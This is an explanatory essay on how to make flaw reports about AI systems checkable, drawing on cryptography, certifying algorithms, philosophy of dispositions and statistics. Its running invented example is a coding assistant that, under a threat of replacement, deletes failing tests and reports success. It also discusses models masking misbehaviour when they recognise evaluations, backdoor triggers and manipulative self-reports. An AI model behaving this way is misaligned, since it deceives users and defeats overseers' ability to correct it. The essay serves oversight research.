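# Concrete Evidence for Flaws in an AI System's Values and Dispositions

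## Why concrete evidence of a flaw can be easier to check than to find

A flaw report states that an AI system has a particular fault. Users, outside security researchers and the developers' own staff write these reports, and an AI system can also write one about itself. The practice borrows much from software bug reporting. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting channels run by AI developers, cybersecurity bodies and incident databases. They define a flaw as any conditions or behaviors that let a system break a stated or unstated policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of its use. They also found that recipients often lack the details they need to sort the reports.

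A leaked password is easy to see once someone points it out, but reports about what a system would do if circumstances changed are harder to judge. Suppose a company uses an AI assistant to write software, and someone reports that the assistant hides its mistakes when told that an error will get it replaced. Normally, when the assistant runs its tests and one fails, it mentions the failure in its summary. The reporter claims that adding a line about replacement to its instructions makes it delete the failing test and write that everything works.

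The reporter is attributing a *disposition* to the assistant, a tendency to act in a certain way if certain conditions arise. The assistant can have this tendency even if those conditions never arise. A disposition to act against what developers or users can rightly expect is a *dispositional flaw*, as opposed to a one-off error. The *trigger* is the input or situation in which the disposition shows itself. Here the trigger is the line about replacement combined with a task on which the assistant makes a mistake, because without a mistake it has nothing to hide. The *overseer* consists of the people who must decide whether the report is true and what to do about it, along with their tools.

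Suppose an overseer is told only that their assistant hides its mistakes under threat. To check this, the overseer has to guess the wording of the threat and the kind of task, and the guesses may all be wrong. If the reporter also attaches the exact instructions, the coding task and the test that fails, the overseer can run the assistant on them and read what it writes. The attached material is a *witness*, meaning evidence that lets another party check a claim without trusting whoever made it. It may take the reporter months to find a witness and the overseer only an afternoon to check it.

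### A factor of RSA-260

The same gap is much clearer in cryptography. In 1991 the company RSA Security published a list of large numbers, each the product of two secret primes, and offered prizes to anyone who could find the primes. The difficulty of finding them protects messages encrypted with RSA, one of the most widely used encryption schemes. On September 3, 2026, Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a string of 130 digits on the social network X, followed by "divides RSA-260". RSA-260 is the 260-digit number on the list, and nobody had factored it before. According to Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*, Lu's only explanation of the method was a dubious remark, perhaps a joke, about "good old paper and pencil".

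It did not matter. Anyone could divide RSA-260 by Lu's number and see that nothing was left over. The blog post *New RSA number factored*, from the same day, gives RSA-260 together with both factors, so a reader with software for long integers can also multiply them back together. Even a pencil gets a little way: one factor ends in 581 and the other in 379, 581 × 379 is 220,199, and RSA-260 does end in 199. (A forger could arrange that much. The full multiplication leaves a forger no room.)

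A witness settles only the claim it comes with, and a related claim needs its own. The division proves that Lu's number is a factor, but proving that the factor is prime takes another test, which is also quick. Gudipati (2026), an entry submitted to an online database of primes within a day of Lu's post, lists the larger factor as prime.

Lu published a full technical account on September 9, which kjfriedo summarizes in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, a news item on the Czech site Root.cz. Lu used the general number field sieve, a well-known factoring algorithm, in open-source software heavily adapted to run on graphics processors. AI coding agents helped adapt and tune the software. The computation took about 4,900 processor-days and cost an estimated $414,000. Before this account appeared, Scientific American had presumed that Lu tried random primes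 until one divided evenly. So for six days the result was beyond doubt even though the public had a wrong idea of the method.

Checking a factor takes one division no matter how it was found, even as finding factors gets easier. Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that an Anthropic researcher used idle graphics processors and the company's AI model Claude to factor RSA-896, sixteen days after the smaller RSA-260 was factored.

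A trigger can work the way Lu's factor did. In the invented case, the reporter may have found the threatening line by luck or through a long automated search, or the assistant itself may have supplied it. The overseer doesn't need to know which, because the test is the same in every case.

### Programs that return a witness

Computer scientists have made this a design principle. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes a user who gives a program an input *x* and gets back an output *y*. Usually the user has no way of knowing whether *y* is correct or the result of a bug. A certifying algorithm therefore returns a witness *w* along with *y*. A separate program, the checker, takes *x*, *y* and *w* and accepts them only if *w* proves that *y* is correct for *x*.

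Their first example is the problem of deciding whether every point in a network of points and lines can be colored red or green so that each line joins a red point to a green one. A conventional program answers only yes or no, so the user learns little. A certifying program that answers yes also returns the coloring, and the checker looks at each line in turn. If the answer is no, the program returns a closed loop with an odd number of lines. Colors must alternate along a loop, so the starting point of an odd loop would need to be both red and green, which makes a valid coloring impossible.

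In this case, finding the loop takes only a little more work than checking it. The program colors one point red, its neighbors green, their neighbors red and so on, and records where each point got its color. If a line joins two points of the same color, the program follows the records from both points back to the start, and the two paths together with that line give the odd loop. The user only needs to see that this particular loop rules out a coloring, and can do so without knowing how the program found it or the theorem that every uncolorable network contains an odd loop.

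Checkers can be far simpler than the programs they check. Mehlhorn and Näher began LEDA, a software library, in 1989. Its module for one harder network problem, finding a largest possible set of connections that share no endpoints, has 280 lines of code, while the checker has 26. Mehlhorn and Näher came to want checkers because at least two of LEDA's major programs were wrong on first release despite extensive testing.

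Two advantages that McConnell and colleagues list also apply directly to flaw reports. The user can trust a checked answer without seeing the program's source code, and an answer that the checker accepts is correct even if someone has tampered with the program. Likewise, a working trigger is equally good evidence whether it comes from a friend, a competitor with a grudge, or an AI system that lies about other things.

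The checker must work from the original input. If a faulty sorting program drops half the items and returns the rest in the correct order, a checker that tests only the order will accept the result. For the same reason, an overseer should run the reporter's trigger on the real assistant, in the version the report concerns, rather than rely on a transcript or on a copy of the model supplied by the reporter.

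Writing a checker also requires a rigorous definition of the problem, and this is where the comparison with arithmetic is weakest. Unlike "divides RSA-260", "hides its mistakes" has several possible meanings. It may or may not cover an assistant that mentions a failing test once, on the last page of a long log. Some person, program or model has to act as *judge* and decide whether an output counts as the misbehavior in the report. The assistant's answers also vary from run to run, while a division always gives the same remainder. Checking a flaw report is therefore seldom as easy or as conclusive as doing a division, even when it is much easier than finding the flaw.

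### Three kinds of claim

The report about the assistant is ambiguous, and whether a single example, or witness, can prove it depends on what it means. If it means that some input makes the assistant hide a mistake, one working example is proof. The reporter produces the input and the overseer runs it. The result settles the question, at least for that input and that behavior, but it doesn't settle what the behavior reveals about the assistant's values.

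*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) examines how hard such an example can be to find. It studies transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, in a simplified form that reads a text and returns a number. The problem is to decide whether, for a given network *T*, any text *w* gives *T(w)* = 1, where 1 can stand for any output of interest, including a bad one. If *w* may be at most *n* symbols long, with *n* written as a row of *n* marks, this problem is NP-complete for the networks the paper considers. Roughly, a proposed *w* is quick to check, but no known method quickly finds one, or rules one out, in every case. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves NP-hardness even for networks with a single layer.

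Without a limit on length, the question becomes undecidable for the idealized networks that Sälzer and colleagues analyze, which means that no algorithm can answer it correctly for all of them. A program that tries every text in turn will eventually find one that works if one exists. Otherwise, it will run forever without establishing that none exists. Real computers store numbers with a fixed number of digits, which makes the question decidable again, but the worst cases remain impractical to solve. All of these results concern worst cases, so they do not show that any particular assistant's trigger is hard to find, and a user may find it by accident in the first week.

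A developer would like to make the opposite claim, that *no* input makes the assistant hide a mistake. A single counterexample would refute this claim, but even ten thousand honest summaries would not prove it, because the assistant could still hide a mistake in the next one. A mathematical proof that covers every input at once could serve as a witness, and researchers in neural network verification look for such proofs. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) states their general problem as determining whether a property *P* holds for a network *F* on every input in a set *X*. One successful family of tools computes limits on the value each neuron can take across all inputs in *X*, and carries these limits through the network to its output.

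Such tools have improved quickly, but they are still far from handling the assistant's case. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that networks of more than a few million neurons are still a challenge in practice. The best-known property in the field is only that a classifier gives the same label to an input and to every slightly altered version of it. Nobody has a comparable formula for whether an assistant is hiding a mistake. In the coloring problem, both answers come with a short witness, but for a large language model only the answer "some input does" reliably has one.

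This puts the two sides of a dispute in unequal positions. A reporter with a working trigger can prove the flaw to a skeptical developer in an afternoon, while a developer whose system is sound has no comparable proof to offer. It also limits what an overseer can conclude from a failed search. If a report comes without concrete evidence and a week of searching finds none, the report becomes less credible, especially if the search was good, but the overseer has not refuted it.

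The reporter might instead mean that the assistant would hide its mistakes in a situation that nobody can create. Perhaps it would do so only just before a real replacement, when it had proof of the replacement that no tester could forge. Or the trigger might include information that nobody can obtain, such as the prime factors of the much larger number RSA-2048. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a monitoring site, still listed that number as unbroken on December 1, 2026. The claim can be true, and the reporter can have good grounds for it. But the overseer can't observe the assistant in that situation, so neither a successful nor a failed demonstration is possible, and any evidence has to come from something other than the trigger.

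### Help from an imperfect system

These distinctions matter for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, because one hopeful argument relies on AI systems helping people find the systems' own faults. Christiano (2017), in *Corrigibility*, calls an AI system corrigible, in the broadest sense, if it helps people work out whether they built the right system, correct their mistakes, stay informed about its behavior, and gain resources and keep effective control of them.

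The argument is that such a system can start out somewhat wrong and still improve. An agent generally prefers to build successors that share its own preferences, so a distortion in those preferences will tend to persist or grow from one generation to the next. A corrigible agent prefers successors that share the *overseer's* preferences. It may know those preferences only approximately, but even then it knows that the overseer would like the approximation to get better. A range of imperfect starting points therefore leads toward the same acceptable outcome, which Christiano calls a "broad basin of attraction", and small mistakes by developers would do little harm.

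Christiano presents this as an informal picture and acknowledges that it has substantial limits. Some small changes to a system would still make it lose its corrigibility. Corrigibility learned from examples can also fail on unusual inputs, so it doesn't adequately protect against such failures. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on the subject, doubts that it would hold up in much more capable systems.

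Suppose the assistant notices that it leaves failing tests out of its summaries when someone threatens to replace it. If it is corrigible enough, it tells the overseer, who can then retrain it, rather than waiting for an outside tester to find the flaw. But the overseer has only the assistant's message to go on. An honest assistant with the flaw would send that message, but so might an honest assistant that is mistaken about itself, or a manipulative one that wants the overseer to waste a month or train away some useful habit. Acting on every such message would let a manipulative system steer its own retraining, while acting on none would leave the honest system's flaw unrepaired even though it is willing to help. If all of these systems are equally likely to send the same message, the message gives the overseer no reason to favor one explanation over another.

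The breadth of the basin is therefore limited by how well the overseer, with the available tools, can tell true reports from false ones. The system's good will alone can't ensure this, but concrete evidence lets the overseer check a report directly. If the assistant attaches the instructions and the coding task, the overseer can run them and see whether the failing test disappears, whatever the motives behind the message. A manipulative system could still choose which of its true flaws to report, and checking those would not reveal the rest.

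## What it means to say that a system would misbehave

Someone who reports that the coding assistant hides its mistakes under threat is describing what it *would* do if threatened, and may be doing so before anyone has threatened it. People often make such claims, as when they call a glass fragile while it sits safely on a shelf. Mumford (1998) notes in *Dispositions* that many descriptions of minds have similar implications. To have a belief, for example, is to be disposed to behave appropriately in certain circumstances.

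Philosophers have tried for about a century to work out what these claims mean. The simplest proposal, the *simple conditional analysis*, is that a thing is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C occurred. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all endorsed it. For the assistant, C is a threat of replacement together with a mistake, and M is deleting the failing test and reporting success. If the analysis is right, one can test for the disposition simply by bringing about C and seeing whether M follows.

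Someone has to specify C and M first, because everyday words seldom do. A fragile thing may shatter, splinter or collapse, and it may do so when struck or when shaken. "Deceptive" is similarly unspecific. Philosophers call a disposition *canonical* when its description states both the condition and the response, as in "disposed to break when struck". Translating "deceptive" into canonical claims takes judgment, and the example of the deleted test is only one of many possible translations. An assistant that behaves honestly in that case could still deceive people in other ways.

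### Finks

Even with C and M in place, the simple analysis can give the wrong answer. The philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a dead wire attached to a device, the *electro-fink*, which detects when a conductor is about to touch the wire and instantly makes the wire live. The wire would conduct electricity if a conductor touched it, so it counts as live under the simple analysis. But it is actually dead until a conductor is about to touch it. In reverse, the device makes a live wire go dead at the moment of contact, so the live wire wrongly counts as dead. A *fink* is anything that adds or removes a disposition in response to the condition that would reveal it.

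In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis (1997) considers an objection about timing. If the reversed device takes a moment to work, some current will flow first, so the wire does conduct. If it works instantly, the example is too fantastic to prove much. Lewis answers that many responses take time. Suppose the response is a current strong and long enough to electrocute someone. An ordinary fast circuit-breaker can then serve as the fink, because it cuts off the current before it can electrocute anyone.

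An AI counterpart needs software outside the model to change its weights (the numbers it learned in training), since these ordinarily stay fixed while a language model answers. For example, a platform might load corrected weights whenever the instructions mention replacement. The correction would arrive in the first second, while the assistant would need twenty minutes to write its code and run the tests before it had anything to hide. The overseer would see an honest summary every time, although the original weights would still have the flaw. A badly made correction could also cause an assistant that never hid mistakes to start hiding them, in which case the test would create the flaw it detects.

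An argument from Lewis supports saying that the original assistant has the flaw, even though it never gets to act on it on this platform. Lewis imagines a sorcerer who is fond of a certain glass. The sorcerer leaves the glass alone but will cast a protective spell the instant anything strikes it. The glass is an exact duplicate of others from the same production line, which are fragile. Lewis holds that exact duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions, so this glass must be fragile too. Anyone who has a model's weights can make an exact duplicate of the model by copying a file. A copy of the assistant on a platform without the correction would delete the failing test, so by his reasoning the original is disposed to delete it too.

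By the same principle, a model's dispositions are distinct from those of its surroundings. Lewis describes Willie, a weakling and a pacifist who is dangerous to mess with because he has a very big brother. The disposition that protects Willie belongs to the brother. Likewise, if a separate filter catches every false summary before users see it, the product may be safe, but the filter hasn't made the assistant honest. A flaw report should therefore make clear whether it concerns the weights or the whole product.

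Lewis's repair of the simple analysis builds on this idea. In slightly simplified form, a thing is disposed to do M in C if and only if it now has some intrinsic property B such that, if C occurred and the thing kept B for long enough, C and B would together cause it to do M. B is the *causal basis* of the disposition. A live wire on the reversed electro-fink has such a property, perhaps its free electrons, and would conduct if it kept it, so it counts as live. The dead wire has no such property until the device supplies one. (Lewis's full version also requires B to be everything that the thing itself contributes to the result. Otherwise a glass with half of what fragility takes, which would gain the other half when struck, would already count as fragile.)

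### Masks

A fragile glass packed carefully in a box won't break if someone strikes it, but it seems no less fragile than before. The packing is a *mask*, a condition that stops a disposition from showing without removing it. Mark Johnston introduced the term, and Alexander Bird described a similar case with an antidote. As *Teleological Dispositions* explains it, the poison may already be acting on someone's body when the antidote stops it from doing more damage, so the person survives even though the poison was disposed to kill.

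A mask, unlike a fink, leaves the causal basis alone and blocks the process that leads from it to the response. Masks are also a problem for Lewis's repair, because the packed glass keeps its structure throughout the blow and still doesn't break. Schlosser, in *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, accepts that the repair fails here and proposes a further modification for masks.

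A model's disposition to misbehave is masked when the model holds back because it recognizes an evaluation, as packing masks a glass's fragility. Suppose the overseer threatens to replace the assistant, but the evaluation uses a thirty-line toy program and an invented company name. The assistant works out that nobody is really going to replace it, and reports the failing test instead of deleting it. Whatever in its weights leads it to delete tests when threatened is still there, but the evaluation has missed it. Repeating the evaluation doesn't help much, because the same cues can mask the flaw each time. The overseer has to find those cues and remove them.

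Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen deny that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck. They say that it is disposed only to break when struck *without packing*, which lets them keep the simple analysis. By the same reasoning, the assistant is disposed to hide mistakes when someone threatens it and it sees no sign of a test. *Teleological Dispositions* objects that Choi's view makes it hard to explain why so many people have had the opposite intuition. Lewis suspects that, for poisons, the two sides may differ only in how they describe the dispositions. People who say that an antidote masks a poison will still want to add that the poison is disposed to kill when taken without the antidote.

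The narrower claim is the useful one for the overseer anyway, because it describes what happens to real users. But the disagreement matters more when the mask is inside the object. Choi imagines an object with the microstructure of a fragile glass and a second intrinsic property that would destroy that microstructure if anything struck the object. Choi denies that this object is fragile, and Toby Handfield suggests more generally that dispositions cannot have internal finks like this one. The view extends to internal masks too, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists half a dozen of its critics.

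Suppose safety training leaves the assistant's habit of deleting tests in place but adds something to the same weights that always blocks it. On Choi's view, this assistant isn't disposed to hide its mistakes. The critics can say that it is, and that the added part masks the disposition. Both sides predict the same behavior today, but the difference should matter to an overseer who plans to train the model further, because new training might remove the block and leave the habit.

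Martin, Bird and others warn that adding "unless something interferes" to a claim to allow for masks can empty it of content. If "interferes" covers anything that could stop a glass from breaking, the claim is only that the glass would break unless it didn't. Likewise, if a reporter responds to every honest summary by saying that the assistant must have recognized the test, no test can count against the reporter's claim. It is better for the reporter to say in advance which signs of a test matter, so that the overseer can remove them and try again.

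### Mimics

In a story that Lewis credits to Daniel Nolan, the Hater of Styrofoam hears the distinctive sound a styrofoam dish makes when struck, comes over and tears the dish apart. The dish counts as fragile under the simple analysis because it would end up broken if someone struck it, but styrofoam isn't fragile. The Hater is a *mimic*, a condition that produces the behavior without the disposition.

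A model that plays a villain on request can appear to misbehave without being disposed to. Suppose a user asks the assistant to act out a story about a rogue program that fears replacement, and in the story the program deletes a failing test and reports that all is well. The text may match a real deception word for word. But the user asked for a performance and knows it is one, so the text is no evidence that the assistant would deceive anyone outside the story. Someone who sees only the output could report a flaw that isn't there, whereas a mask can lead them to miss a real one.

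Lewis explains the styrofoam case by saying that fragile things break by a certain direct and standard process, and the dish would break by another. Not every disposition includes this condition. HIV kills mostly by weakening the body's defenses so that other infections become fatal, and people rightly call it a lethal virus. So whether an indirect route counts depends on the claim. If the claim is that the assistant's work leaves users with untested code, it matters little whether the assistant deleted the test itself or got another program to do it. If the claim is that the assistant is dishonest, the route matters a great deal, and it isn't enough that the outputs match those of a dishonest assistant. This is one reason researchers run separate experiments on whether a model's behavior reflects its values.

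### A share of the cases

Testing remains useful despite finks, masks and mimics. Lewis considers the simple analysis false but accepts it as a rough generalization, since most fragile things do break when struck. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman develop this idea into an analysis on which a thing is disposed to do M in C if it would do M in a suitable proportion of the specific situations in which C occurs. A glass would survive being struck in a box, but it would break in most other situations, so it is fragile. A steel bar is not fragile, because it would break only in a few contrived cases.

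This fits a system whose answers vary from run to run. It also allows for degrees, so one assistant can be more disposed than another to hide its mistakes. Counting is difficult because there are infinitely many possible situations, and some should weigh more than others, but nobody has a clear rule for the weights. An overseer faces a version of this problem when choosing test cases. If all of them look like tests, a thousand honest summaries cover only situations in which the disposition is masked.

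Gebharter (2021) concludes in *A causal Bayes net analysis of dispositions* that some conditional accounts handle some of the counterexamples, but none handles all of them satisfactorily. Overseers can work without a finished theory, but they need to look for anything in a test that could change, block or imitate the disposition they want to observe.

### The match that nobody put in water

Every case so far has involved some test, even if a misleading one, but for many dispositions the triggering condition never occurs. Philosophers in the early twentieth century distrusted dispositions partly because claims about them seemed to refer to states of affairs that never come about. Rudolf Carnap wanted to tie dispositional terms to observation, and in *Testability and Meaning* (1936) he showed why an obvious way of doing so fails.

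Try defining "*x* is soluble in water" as "whenever *x* is in water, *x* dissolves". In the logic Carnap was using, an "if ... then" statement is true whenever its first part is false. Now take a wooden match that burned up yesterday without ever touching water. For every moment *t*, "the match is in water at *t*" is false, so "if the match is in water at *t*, it dissolves at *t*" is true. By the definition, the match was soluble. But it was made of wood, and wood doesn't dissolve. (The same definition would give an assistant that nobody ever threatened every flaw that threats are supposed to reveal, and every corresponding virtue.)

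Carnap's alternative is a *reduction sentence*, which puts the test condition first:

If *x* is in water at time *t*, then *x* is soluble if and only if *x* dissolves at *t*.

This determines whether the word "soluble" applies to something only if that thing goes into water. Everything else, including the burned match, falls into what Carnap calls a region of indeterminateness. Further laws can shrink this region. One such law is that two bodies of the same substance are either both soluble or both insoluble. Since other pieces of wood have failed to dissolve, it follows that the match was insoluble. But if nobody has ever put a body's substance in water, the term still neither applies nor fails to apply to that body.

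We could define "soluble" to cover only things that have dissolved in water, which would make every untested thing insoluble, or we could define it to include every untested thing as well. Carnap rejects both definitions because scientists want to leave untested cases open until they discover more laws. The corresponding rules for AI would be to treat every untested model as sound or every untested model as flawed. An overseer may have to adopt one of them as a policy, for instance by refusing to release untested models, but neither rule shows what a particular model would do.

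Carnap's law about substances also has an AI version. If one copy of a set of weights hides its mistakes under certain instructions, other copies run the same way will tend to do so too. Extending the result to a different model with similar training is much less secure, and would need evidence that such models usually share their flaws. If nobody has put any model into the situation in question, there is no test result to generalize from.

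### Was Jones brave?

In the essay "Truth", the British philosopher Michael Dummett raised the same difficulty about a person. Jones is dead and never faced danger. It's natural to say that he was either brave or not, even if nobody can now find out which. One way to defend this is to say that his bravery depends on whether he would have acted bravely in danger. Dummett objected that we might learn every fact of the kind that usually supports claims about how someone would have acted, and still have no ground for saying either that Jones would have acted bravely or that he wouldn't.

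The realist answers that Jones's character made one of the two claims true, whether or not anyone could discover it. The anti-realist doubts that there must be any such fact. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Dummett (1925—2011)*, Dummett's anti-realism starts from the idea that understanding a sentence means being able to recognize what would count as evidence for or against it. On that view, nothing guarantees that every statement is determinately true or false. The two sides can agree about anyone who has faced danger, and *A guide to reading "The Reality of the Past"*, a university teaching page on Dummett, explains that they disagree only where there is no evidence of whether the person was brave.

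The dispute affects which arguments are valid. Suppose an overseer decides to keep a separate log of test results because the log is worthwhile if the assistant has the flaw, and still worthwhile for catching ordinary errors if it lacks the flaw. A realist accepts this argument. An anti-realist won't assume that the assistant either has the flaw or lacks it, so they need another argument for the log, though a good one is probably easy to find.

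The realist has a better case with a trained network than with Jones. Defending a hidden fact about Jones means appealing to something as elusive as character, but the network's weights are a present fact that anyone with the file can inspect. Together with the input and the random draws used in choosing words, they determine the output. If an overseer can write down an exact input but hasn't run it yet, the claim about what the network would do is like a sum that nobody has added up. Even an anti-realist can accept that this claim is true or false, because there is a procedure that will settle it.

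Researchers can have all the weights without understanding them. In Lewis's terms, the realist holds that if the assistant is disposed to hide its mistakes, some property B of the weights is the causal basis of that flaw. B may be spread over billions of numbers, and perhaps nobody knows how to recognize it. The realist can therefore maintain that a report about what the assistant would do in an unstaged situation is already true, while admitting that no one, including the overseer, can confirm it. This view gives researchers a reason to keep studying the weights.

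The anti-realist will ask what finding in the weights would count for or against the report, and if nobody can answer, sees no reason to insist that the assistant either has the flaw or lacks it. That conclusion goes too far if the situation is definite and we just don't understand the weights well enough, because the network would still produce some output or range of outputs there. But the question is fair when the situation is vague. "Just before a real replacement" could describe millions of different inputs, and the assistant might hide its mistakes on some and not on others. Even complete knowledge of the weights wouldn't settle whether the report is true until someone said which inputs count and on how many of them the assistant must hide its mistakes. Practical substitutes for a test need the same decision, because evidence from the weights can support a report only if the report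 is definite enough.

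## What a checkable flaw report contains

An overseer who has the exact instructions, a coding task and a failing test can test the claim that the coding assistant hides its mistakes when threatened. A full check requires more, because the assistant's answers vary from run to run. The invented report below includes everything needed for a full check.

| Part of the report | Entry for the coding assistant |
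|---|---|
| Model and settings | The dated version of the model, at temperature 1 (temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each word) |
| Input and tools | The full instructions, with the line "Any error will lead to your replacement"; 100 coding tasks with their files; access to a terminal |
| Predicted behavior | The assistant deletes or disables a failing test, and its final summary doesn't mention the failure |
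| Judge | A script that compares the test files before and after, and a second model, with its instructions attached, that reads the summary |
| Number of runs | 100 with the line about replacement and 100 without it, one per task |
| Rate with the trigger | 31 of 100 |
| Baseline rate | 2 of 100 |
| Rule broken | The assistant must tell users about failed tests |

If the reporter leaves out the version, the overseer may test the wrong model, because developers often replace the model behind a product name. Suppose the reporter described dishonest summaries in January and the overseer sees only honest ones in March. The overseer can't tell whether the reporter was wrong or the developer has released a new model since. Testing at a different temperature can also change how often a behavior appears.

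The full input includes text that users never see, such as a platform's instruction to keep summaries under fifty words. That instruction might lead the assistant to leave a failing test out of its summary to save space, and an overseer who tests the assistant without the instruction would not reproduce the omission. The overseer also has to give the assistant the same tools, since an assistant that can't change files can't delete a test.

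The reporter needs to state the predicted behavior before the overseer runs any tests, because otherwise almost any oddity can pass for confirmation. If a reporter would accept any of twenty kinds of odd behavior, and each occurs independently in 2% of runs, a single run has a 33% chance of showing at least one.

The judge in the example consists of a script that checks whether the test is gone and a model that checks whether the summary mentions it. The overseer needs the model's exact instructions, because a small change in wording can change the count. It also helps to have some outputs that people have already classified, so the overseer can measure how often the judge is wrong.

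Counts are more useful than percentages. A rate of 31% could come from 5 runs in 16, where the usual 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 59%, or from 31 in 100, where it is 22% to 41%.

Reporters easily forget to state the rule the assistant broke, because it seems obvious to them. Without it, an overseer could confirm every number in the table and still reply that the assistant did what it was supposed to do, perhaps because the developer wants it to remove outdated tests. Longpre and colleagues also count breaches of unstated policies as flaws, but if the developer hasn't published the rule, the reporter has to write it down and argue for it.

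### Two rates

The table gives two rates because one would be ambiguous. *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives a definition that makes the comparison precise. The paper is about *backdoors*, hidden behaviors that an attacker plants in a model by tampering with its training data, but the definition applies to triggers of any origin.

Let *C* be the set of prompts that the claim covers and *s* the trigger. For each response *r*, the judge gives Ψ(*r*) = 1 if the response shows the misbehavior and Ψ(*r*) = 0 if it doesn't. The model has the backdoor if two conditions hold:

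- When *s* is added to prompts from *C*, the average of Ψ(*r*) is at least α.
- When the same prompts go in without *s*, the average of Ψ(*r*) is at most λ.

Here α must be much larger than λ, where both are averages over the prompts and the random variation in the model's responses. In one of the models that Shen and colleagues poisoned, the trigger was the word SUDO. The model complied with 79.4% of harmful requests that contained the word and 14.5% of those that didn't, so a tester who sent only requests containing it would have overestimated the trigger's effect.

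The definition doesn't fix α or λ, or how far apart they must be, so the reporter has to choose. A gap between 1% and 0.01% might be worth a report if the misbehavior is sabotage. A model that doesn't meet the definition can still have a serious flaw. If the assistant hid mistakes in 30% of runs with the threat and 28% without it, the threat would hardly matter, but the overseer would have a worse problem than the one in the report.

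The overseer's choice of comparison for the trigger also matters. Adding any line changes the prompt, and a line like "Any error will appear in the log" might have the same effect as the threat, which would mean the real trigger is broader than the reporter thinks. Shen and colleagues saw something similar when one of their models wrote insecure code after phrases that nobody had planted. A few runs with a neutral line of about the same length can help show whether the model is responding to the threat or just to a reminder.

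If an assistant hides its mistakes in 31% of runs across 100 tasks, it may do so every time on 31 of the tasks and never on the other 69, or about a third of the time on all of them. One run per task can't distinguish these patterns. Ten runs on each of twenty tasks would distinguish them, and the overseer would learn whether to look for something peculiar about certain tasks.

### How many runs a check takes

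Suppose a behavior appears with probability *p* in each run, and that the runs are independent. The chance that it stays away for *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

At the reported rate of 31%, ten runs give the overseer about a 98% chance of seeing a hidden mistake. Rarer behavior takes far more runs to detect. If *p* is 1%, 50 runs give only about a 39% chance, so an overseer who stops there will probably miss a real flaw. Reaching a 95% chance takes 299 runs at that rate and 2,995 at a rate of 0.1%. In general, the number is close to 3 divided by *p*. This is another reason to state the rate, because without it the overseer can't tell when a failed search counts against the report.

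These figures assume a perfect judge. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless outputs. In 300 runs, it will produce about six false hits even if the assistant never hides a mistake, and the chance of at least one false hit is 99.8%. If the assistant does hide mistakes in 1% of runs, the overseer can expect about three true hits among roughly nine flagged outputs. Somebody therefore has to read the flagged outputs before anyone can conclude that the behavior occurred at least once.

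A judge can also miss real cases. If it misses half of them, a behavior that occurs in 1% of runs is counted in only 0.5%, and a 95% chance of catching it at least once requires 598 runs instead of 299.

An overseer who has measured both kinds of error can correct for them. If the judge catches a share *h* of real cases and wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless ones, the share of outputs it flags will be on average

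*q* = *ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*, which gives *p* = (*q* − *f*)/(*h* − *f*).

If *h* = 90% and *f* = 2%, the 31 flagged runs in 100 correspond to a true rate of about 33%. The two flagged baseline runs correspond to a true rate of zero and may both be the judge's mistakes. The correction assumes that the judge errs equally often in both conditions. This can fail if, for example, threats make the assistant write longer, more apologetic summaries that the judge misclassifies more often.

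The overseer also has to ask whether chance could explain the gap between the two rates. The invented report has 33 flagged runs, 31 of them with the threat. If the threat made no difference, each flagged run would be about equally likely to come from either condition, and a split at least this lopsided in favor of the threat would occur less than once in ten million tries. A report of three flagged runs with the threat and one without, also out of 100 runs each, is much weaker evidence, because chance alone would produce a split at least that lopsided 31% of the time.

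### Why a good find needs fresh runs

The coin-toss argument assumes that the reporter chose the threat before seeing the results. Often the reporter chose it afterward, because a search program had tried thousands of prompts and kept the best one.

Suppose the assistant hides a mistake in 2% of runs regardless of its instructions, and a program tries 5,000 different threats with ten runs each. By chance, about four of the threats will produce three or more hidden mistakes. Someone who reports one of these can truthfully claim a rate of at least 30% and attach genuine transcripts. But the threat has no effect, so if the overseer runs it another hundred times, about two of the runs will show a hidden mistake.

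The original ten runs can't count toward the check, because the program picked the threat based on their results. Fresh runs avoid this bias without relying on the reporter to remember and disclose how many prompts the program tried. The overseer should set the number of runs beforehand, because stopping once the count looks convincing would bring the same bias back.

Even a real trigger will usually look weaker when retested. The prompt that ranked first among thousands probably got there partly by luck, which doesn't carry over to the retest. A drop from 40% to 31% therefore doesn't refute the original finding.

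Fresh runs are just as necessary when the evidence is a single shocking transcript. A language model chooses words partly by chance, so it has a tiny probability of producing any of a vast range of texts, including many its developer would object to. Anyone who draws enough samples will eventually get one of these. The transcript proves that the assistant can produce the text, but to show a disposition, the reporter has to show that the assistant produces it more often than would be expected from such flukes.

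### Flaws that no single transcript can show

A transcript of the coding assistant either contains a hidden mistake or it doesn't, so the overseer can judge transcripts one at a time. Other flaws don't appear in any single transcript. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) worked out this difference for computer systems in general. They model a system as the set of all its *traces*, where a trace is the sequence of states in a single execution.

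A *safety property* forbids a "bad thing" in a trace. Under Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider's definition, an observer must be able to detect the bad thing in finite time, and no later event may be able to undo it. For example, a safety property might forbid a program to write to the network after it has read from a file. A single trace in which the program does so is enough to prove a violation, however well the program behaves in every other trace.

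Many rules for an assistant have this form, but the second condition needs care. An assistant that deletes a failing test hasn't yet hidden a mistake, since it might restore the test or mention it at the end. It has hidden the mistake only when it sends a final summary that leaves the failure out. A rule that the assistant must tell the user *eventually* is never broken at any particular point, because the admission might always come in the next message. Clarkson and Schneider would class it as a *liveness property*, which no finite transcript can violate. The reporter can solve this by adding a deadline to the rule.

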